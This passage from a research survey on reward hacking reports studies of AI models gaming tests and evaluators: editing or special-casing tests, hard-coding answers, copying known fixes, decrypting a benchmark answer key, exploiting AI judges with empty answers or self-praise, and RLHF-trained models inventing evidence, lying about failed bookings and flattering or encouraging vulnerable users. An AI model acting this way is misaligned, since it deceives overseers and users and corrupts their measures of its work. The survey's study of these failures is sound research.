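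*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current language models exploit such openings. Its benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a mock file system to 21 text games, with tools for listing, reading and writing files. The researchers planted the exploits themselves, so a program can detect their use without a person or an AI judge interpreting the model's behaviour. They tested twelve models without training them, giving each five runs per game and three rounds per run. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the model used a planted exploit at least once.

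| Planted exploit | Games | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's rules | 5 | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| File containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| File showing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| File that changes what the opponent reads | 8 | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

Only the solutions that use bugs are clearly simulator exploits. The Tower of Hanoi program, for example, accepts a large disk on top of a smaller one, which the puzzle forbids, and the Sudoku program accepts zeros. The models could find the faulty code in the file system, so unlike the hide-and-seek agents, they didn't need millions of attempts to discover the bugs. A model that copies the solution file passes a working check without solving the puzzle, so copying is an automated-evaluator case.

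The bugs had the highest average rate, but they are also the easiest of the four to trigger by mistake, because the game accepts the move when a model misplaces a disk. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that less capable models may do this inadvertently, but they argue that most hacks are deliberate. They cite written reasoning in which models recognise the rules before breaking them, and the finding that a model that has hacked once almost always does so again. However, they measured that repetition with solution files in Wordle, so it is weak evidence about the bugs. The comparison between models is also rough. Each model had only 25 runs on the bugs, so the gap between GPT-5.4 at 28 percent and its smaller version at 40 percent is three runs.

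In further tests on three puzzles, with both the bug and the solution file available, five models mostly hacked more as the puzzles got harder. Harder versions of Tower of Hanoi need more moves, which gives more chances for an accidental hack. That can't explain a rise in Wordle, where the researchers made the puzzle harder by allowing fewer guesses. Telling the models to follow the rules lowered the rate, and explicitly forbidding hacks lowered it further, but not to zero. Threatening to replace the models if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less.

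## How do solutions exploit automated evaluators?

A solution exploits an automated evaluator, such as a test suite or an AI judge, when it scores well without doing the task, even though the evaluator is working as designed. Suppose a function has to report whether a number is prime, and the test tries only 7, 8 and 11. A function that answers "yes" to 7 and 11 and "no" to everything else will pass. An agent that finds a copy of the correct function and submits it will also pass, without solving the problem itself. A neural network evaluator may have learned to reward a feature that merely correlates with good work, such as length.

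### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Most coding benchmarks don't distinguish passes earned by cheating from legitimate ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating detectable by using tests that contradict the task. A language model altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a real bug in an open-source project, and for 103 short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the written description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers at once. The models being tested were told to follow the description, and to stop and report any test that disagreed with it. Any pass is therefore a hack, so the pass rate measures how often models exploit the tests.

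GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods into four types. Some programs detected the test and returned the expected output. Others counted how often the test had called them, so that they could return a different answer when the same input was repeated. A third type returned an object that counts as equal to anything. In the remaining cases, the model edited the tests.

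The first three types leave the evaluator intact, but the fourth, editing the tests, changes it and so belongs under scoring and training code. The headline rates therefore combine both classes of hack, in proportions that vary by model. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their hacks, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods at least 14 percent of the time.

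Hacking rates also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 hacked up to 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from above 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt told models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it seems harsh to call every pass cheating. But both models still hacked more than 85 percent of the time under a second prompt that left out the instruction to pass the tests, so contradictory instructions can't be the whole explanation.

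Zhong and colleagues tried several other changes on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests brought successful hacks close to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop in performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from hacking in other ways. Letting a model withdraw and ask for human help cut GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

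ImpossibleBench measures what models do when given tasks they cannot pass honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) contrasts this with its own tasks, which have honest solutions. It describes the impossible tasks as a test of whether a model can fabricate a pass, not of how readily it would take a shortcut it didn't need.

### Hard-coding when an honest solution exists

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary programming. It gave them 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could read and edit most of the tests. It held out 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. Nine of the problems turned out to be ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. The table gives the number of problems on which three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers or used a heuristic, meaning a partial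 method that passes many of the tests but does not solve the problem.

| Agent | Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems is a small sample, but agents hard-coded far more often when a correct program could still fail, which agrees with ImpossibleBench. The 30 heuristic solutions are harder to judge. One kind computes the answer properly for small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call such solutions misaligned but don't call them reward hacks, since a programmer who can't solve a problem might submit the same thing as a best effort. Most designers would probably accept the program as a best effort if it came with a note disclosing its limits.

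Held-out tests caught hard-coding imperfectly, even though an agent can't store answers to questions it hasn't seen. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed a rare case, while three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test. In several runs, Claude hard-coded so few answers that it failed even the visible tests, so a study of only the passing programs would have missed these attempts.

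Gabor and colleagues had more success with AI judges that read the code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and, as far as they know, missed no hacks. But they had only 12 confirmed hacks among 308 submissions, and people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. Zhong and colleagues had far more examples, and their AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of hacks on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where a change may involve several files. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool prefer a new setting to an outdated one. It made the tool prefer the outdated one, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

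### Satisfying a shallow check

A check can also be shallow because it tests for a result but not for how the result came about. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating and had people confirm the successful cases. In one of its benchmarks, CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a particular known flaw in a server's software. The scoring program checks for an effect on the server, which in some tasks is a failure to respond. CAISI found that several models had instead overwhelmed the server with data. The scoring program correctly recorded that the server had stopped responding, but that was no evidence that the models could exploit the flaw. Models did this in at least 4.8 percent of the logs, according to CAISI's overview by Hamin and Edelman.

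In another case, o4-mini had to repair a program in which an internal check failed under certain conditions, and it disabled the check. The check was part of the program, not the tests, so the evaluator was intact, but it passed a program that still had its bug. CAISI found this sort of solution from o4-mini in 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and none from the four other models it examined.

### Training against a faulty checker

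Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. If the program accepts some wrong answers, training may reinforce those too. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and states which go east, and the model must write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives the correct directions for the listed trains.

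A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Models sometimes disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has any of certain individually numbered cars. To expose these answers, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, left the colours and other features alone, and checked the same answer again. Only a rule that doesn't depend on the old names still works after the renaming.

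They tested each model on 1,000 puzzles. Models without this kind of training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never used the shortcut. GPT-5 used it 4 times and the much smaller GPT-5-nano 368 times. GPT-5-mini never used it at the lowest reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium and more than 80 times at the highest. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods and Helff and colleagues had to assume what they were. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, which are openly documented, had this kind of training and never used the shortcut. A later version of the larger one, trained this way for longer, used it 13 times.

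Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker that renames everything. For the first copy, the scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250 of 500. Then the ordinary checker's score kept climbing while the renaming checker's score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a scale of 10 by the end. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The training runs differed only in the checker used, so the ordinary checker's flaw must have caused the shortcut, at least in this small model and on this kind of puzzle.

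Shortcuts were more common on harder train puzzles, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse on ImpossibleBench, where models hacked more on tasks whose original versions were easy. The two findings are compatible because honest attempts are less likely to succeed on harder train puzzles but always fail on ImpossibleBench, whatever the difficulty. Cheating on ImpossibleBench also requires understanding the codebase, which is harder when the codebase is complicated.

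Training doesn't always have this effect. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game in which the models could also rewrite the test or the problem. Those hacks fall under scoring and training code, but the experiment helps show what training contributes. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then took the others and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions by o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent cheated. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but this filter can't remove cheating that passes. After reinforcement learning, one of these models hacked 96 percent of the time, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly ever did.

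*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival views among researchers of such results. One is that training tolerates checker errors, even when noise affects up to 20 percent of verdicts, and that any hacking comes from the original model. The other is that training amplifies the hacking. Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of error. If a checker errs at random, no way of answering benefits more from the errors than another, so the model has no exploit to learn. The train checker made the same error every time a model listed names, so listing names is a strategy that training can find.

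Developers can't easily notice this while it is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training doesn't help detect wrong answers that the checker accepted, because the record holds only the checker's verdicts, which are the same for accepted errors and correct answers. Someone has to check a sample of the answers another way, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains.

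### Answers within reach

An agent can also pass a sound test by finding the answer and copying it. Passing this way doesn't show that the agent could solve the problem itself. More thorough tests would not catch the copying, because the copied solution is correct.

Benchmarks made from real bugs are especially vulnerable to exploitation because someone has already fixed each bug. A software project's version history records every saved change, so if the agent's copy includes changes made after the bug report, it includes the fix. Evaluators at Poolside, a company that develops AI models, noticed this when one of their training runs gained 20 percent over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that the new score, about 64 percent, would have put the model at the top of the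 leaderboard, above much bigger ones. Scores on other benchmarks did not jump, and the team soon found that the task files contained the full version history.

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, measured how common this is. It had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without telling the auditor which had passed. As Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports, the model had retrieved a known fix in 63 percent of its successes. In 57 percent of all attempts it found the fix on the public web, and in 9 percent it found it in the version history. Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again:

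| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The 63 percent of passes that used a copied fix account for about 55 of Opus's 87 points, but restricting access lowered the score by only 14. So the model could apparently have fixed roughly three-quarters of those bugs itself. This is a crude estimate from separate runs, and losing the web may also have removed some legitimate help. Still, copying was much more common than the inflation of the score would suggest. An error of 14 or 20 points is also substantial compared with recent progress on the benchmark. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

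Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But the audit's largest drop was for Cursor's own model, so the results are harder to dismiss as marketing. Jain concedes that some tests are meant to measure how well agents use the surroundings of a real codebase, and that broad access may be part of such a task. Retrieval becomes a hack when people take the score as a measure of whether the model can fix the bug by itself.

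CAISI similarly judges whether a measurement is valid by the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model broke a rule or should have known better. Its logs included several cases of models retrieving answers. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string, GPT-5 found the string or a walkthrough online in three runs, and o3 did so in one. In another puzzle, someone had accidentally left the string in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair.

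Models successfully retrieved answers in only 0.3 percent of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1 percent of its SWE-bench logs. CAISI calls these figures lower bounds. Its models were also older than those in Cursor's audit, where an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point under restricted access. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and has rewritten its prompts, which had contained no rule against looking up Cybench answers.

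Blocking particular pages may not be enough if the model can work out which test it is taking. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and its makers published the answers only in encrypted form. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (March 2026), a record in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes how the model recognised that it was being evaluated, identified BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. Its answers were correct, and the scoring was unchanged.

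The effect on the published scores was small. In its corrected report on the model, Anthropic lowered the best score for a single agent from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after an improved search found three more unintended solutions. For a team of agents, the search flagged 11 answers, and the agents still got 8 of those questions right when Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran them. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers from the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 5 were still right. As with the copied bug fixes, a model that found the answer could often have solved the problem without it.

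### How far a reward model can be trusted

Programs can't check whether an essay is good or an explanation is clear, so for such tasks developers often train a reward model. This is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts how highly they would rate a new one. Its predictions are reliable only for answers like those it learned from, and training another model to score well on it produces answers that are less and less like those.

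Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly optimising against an automated evaluator goes wrong. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

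They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the language model's original and final behaviour. KL is zero if the model gives every answer the same probability as before, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. With d standing for the square root of KL, the gold score R followed one of two curves. The first is for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite:

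R = d(α − βd).

The second is for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d).

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later bends down. Both depend on the proxy. The gold score starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations.

Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic. For this method KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. With n = 10, KL is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so d is 1.18 and R is 1.18 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.18) = 0.83. Larger samples give:

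| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks where d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. Beyond 148 answers, adding more to choose from makes the chosen answer worse, although its proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it still predicted well.

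Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training examples. If longer answers were always better in those examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent random error with the same variance as the quality, half of any gain on the proxy would be real, and the gold score would never go down.

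Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores curved downward less. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not reach its peak gold score noticeably earlier, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can. The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any errors such models make in predicting human preferences.

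Some later methods train the language model directly on the preferences, without a reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. This is weak evidence for the exact formula, since a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

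Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimisation. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It implies that safety improves very slowly with more data. Doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer who started with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion.

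### Goblins

Reward models and similar signals can also have small, unintended biases that do little harm in any one answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often, usually in metaphors, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The habit grew in later models. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin".

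During training, OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy personality's playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. OpenAI applied the signal only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI's explanation is that a habit learned in one setting can spread to others, and that developers then strengthen it by reusing the model's answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it had the same habit and needed an instruction to suppress it.

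OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of evaluator produced the signal. The case belongs here because the signal was meant to reward playfulness but overrated one sign of it, which the company treated as a defect and removed. A slight, consistent error in the scores was enough to cause the behavior, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to fool anyone.

### Fooling AI judges

An AI judge is a language model given written grading instructions, often with a correct answer to compare against or a list of criteria called a rubric. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges with ten responses that had no content, some of them only punctuation. GPT-4o accepted such responses as correct up to 35 percent of the time. The paper's own judges, built to resist this trick, almost never accepted them.

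A model can discover the weakness by itself during training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a training run in which the model ended up writing little more than an opening phrase that promised some reasoning, because the judge rewarded it. According to the survey, this happens because judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the response, and larger models do this more. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for reward models, which became more robust with size. But a reward model only predicts a rating, while a judge that can answer the question can be distracted by its own answer.

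Researchers have found other weaknesses by searching for them. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) lists phrases of one to four words that raise a judge's score when added to a text. Several are clumsy strings of praise, and others are unrelated to the text. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, reports that such phrases can push scores to the maximum regardless of the text's quality. These attacks show that the weakness exists, but not that a model would find the same phrases during training.

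Rubrics break a judgement into smaller questions, such as whether an answer cites a source, but models can still exploit them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models learned to add long assessments of their own work, which led the judge to wrongly mark more criteria as met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and says that hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. Giving every answer an extra point does no harm, because training depends only on how answers' scores compare, but giving an extra point for self-praise trains the model to praise itself.

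This also explains why an AI judge can do well in a study like EvilGenie but badly as a source of reward. The coding agents in that study had not trained against the judge, so they had not learned to write programs with the features it overrates.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for judge exploitation by grading the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used for training and a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores climb relative to the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. A fixed bias in either judge can't cause that change. The test misses exploitation of a weakness that both judges share, because both scores would rise together.

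## How do solutions exploit human raters?

People can often recognise good work that they could not have defined. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train agents without a hand-written reward function. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which clip was better. A reward model learned to predict the choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. People judged less than one percent of what the agent did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour.

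Developers now train chatbots in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards whatever people approve of. A solution exploits a human rater when the rater approves work they would reject if they knew all the relevant facts.

Even careful raters can mistake a bad solution for a good one when they have too little time or see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If the installation fails and the assistant hides the error message, the user can't tell whether anything went wrong. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success will prefer it to one with an error, so training on those preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors.

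Lang and colleagues write G for the true value of a sequence of events and G_obs for the value the rater expects after seeing the visible part. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximize average G_obs. They proved that when the same events always look the same to the rater, a policy that is best by G_obs but not by G must make results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), give up some real value to make good work more visible (overjustification), or both. Real raters lack the exact knowledge of the agent's behavior and the perfect reasoning that would prevent this problem.

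### How errors become reward

Suppose raters approve 90 percent of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its approval rate is

0.9p + f(1 − p).

Now compare two ways of answering the same hard questions. The persuasive model cites more evidence, some of it invented, and never sounds unsure.

| Way of answering | Correct answers | Wrong answers approved (f) | Overall approval |
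|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 30% | 66% |
| Persuasive | 55% | 60% | 76.5% |

Training on approval favours the persuasive model, even though that model is right less often. It also rewards the persuasive model less for becoming more accurate. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.9 − f points of approval, which is 0.6 for the plain model but only 0.3 for the persuasive one.

Persuasion raises approval most on questions the model usually gets wrong. If p is the share of questions the model gets right and f is the share of its wrong answers that raters approve, raising f by one point adds 1 − p points of approval. That is 0.4 points when the model is right 60 percent of the time and 0.05 when it is right 95 percent of the time. If f stayed at 30 percent whatever the model wrote, the model could only gain approval by being right more often. A high but fixed rater error rate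 therefore does less harm than one the model can influence.

Real raters' errors seem to follow patterns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer rating questions without a settled opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Training can exploit such a lean, as it exploited the train-puzzle checker's consistent error.

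### A claw in front of the camera

In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. OpenAI reports that the robot instead held its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

The camera recorded the scene accurately, but a flat image from one angle shows little about how far apart two things are, and the viewers drew the wrong conclusion. The case therefore crosses both the sensor and human-rater boundaries, with the human rater as primary because it comes later. The fix also targeted the viewers' judgement, by giving them a way to interpret the same view. The sensor is still listed because a second camera might have worked too.

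### Fooling a person or fooling a reward model

The claw's reward came from a reward model trained on people's choices. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish two ways this can fail. People may give mistaken feedback, as they did with the claw, or the reward model may generalise badly from accurate feedback.

We can tell whether an output exploits the reward model or the human raters by showing it to the raters. If they reject it, only the reward model was wrong, and the case belongs under automated evaluators. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured describe this kind of failure. If the raters approve the output, the case belongs under human raters, because the reward model has only reproduced a mistake it learned from them.

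*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) points out that a model does less harm when it fools only the reward model, because people can still recognise bad output and refuse it. Fooling only the reward model is also easier, since training optimises its score directly. To mislead people as well, a trick has to carry over from the reward model to them.

### Convincing wrong answers

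Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether such tricks carry over. In one, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult problems. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgements of similar arguments. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

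The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table includes approvals of wrong answers only for questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
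|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct answers barely rose. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers, so laziness does not explain the change. On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, the model made up statistics and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, and some of these programs passed every test a judge wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness for comparison, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong.

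The programming result first exploited an automated evaluator, because only two tests determined the reward. It also fooled people because their checks had the same weakness.

A later re-examination casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 percent of the reading questions unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

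Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. So the full passages made it possible to learn the task, but the other changes must also have affected the hacking.

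Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the missing passages were left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the choice. In the calculation above, a rater who can't see the passage approves right and wrong answers about equally often, so the reward favors persuasive answers over unpersuasive ones but not right answers over wrong ones.

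The re-examination did not repeat the human study, and it tested only one of the three setups. It found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. These models' answers did mislead the judges, but the experiment is poor evidence that well-built RLHF would produce such models.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often misled people with true statements.

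### Singling out users

A model usually has no information about its paid raters, but users tell a chatbot about their lives, and developers can train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they leave. Carroll, one of the critics of the Wen experiment, had earlier studied the possible effects of training on such ratings with Williams and colleagues. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the highly rated ones and away from the badly rated ones.

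The experiments used four settings. In the booking setting, the assistant's tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when told of an error. The model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the political setting, it learned to agree with extreme opinions. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded support. In the last setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

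At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, so they limited such feedback to a small share of users, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice, without being told that they were gullible.

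Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and when 2 percent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better. But in the booking setting, filtering led the model to replace lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage the user, which are harder to catch.

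Williams and colleagues had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning, and it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, but note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Cases where a chatbot manipulates its user fall under human raters, because the chatbot reaches the user only through conversation, which is the rater's normal input. They would fall under scoring and training code if manipulating a user counted as altering the rater. Krakovna and colleagues count nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy as a form of tampering.

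The study's obvious weakness is that language models played all of the users. Williams and colleagues also admit that one setting was unrealistic, because simulated users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. But the study's central assumption is only that some real people reward replies that harm them, and later evidence supports it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than usual.

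The most serious distortions of belief occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already thought. Because these are ratings of existing replies, they show what training on thumbs-up data might reward, but they don't show that Claude learned to target particular users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions on April 27 to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

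OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

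OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and its other evaluations looked good. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have exposed the sycophancy, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will probably do so in a trial as well.

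This is the clearest case of a model exploiting human raters in a widely used product, but its cause is less certain than it would be in an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

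### Overselling finished work

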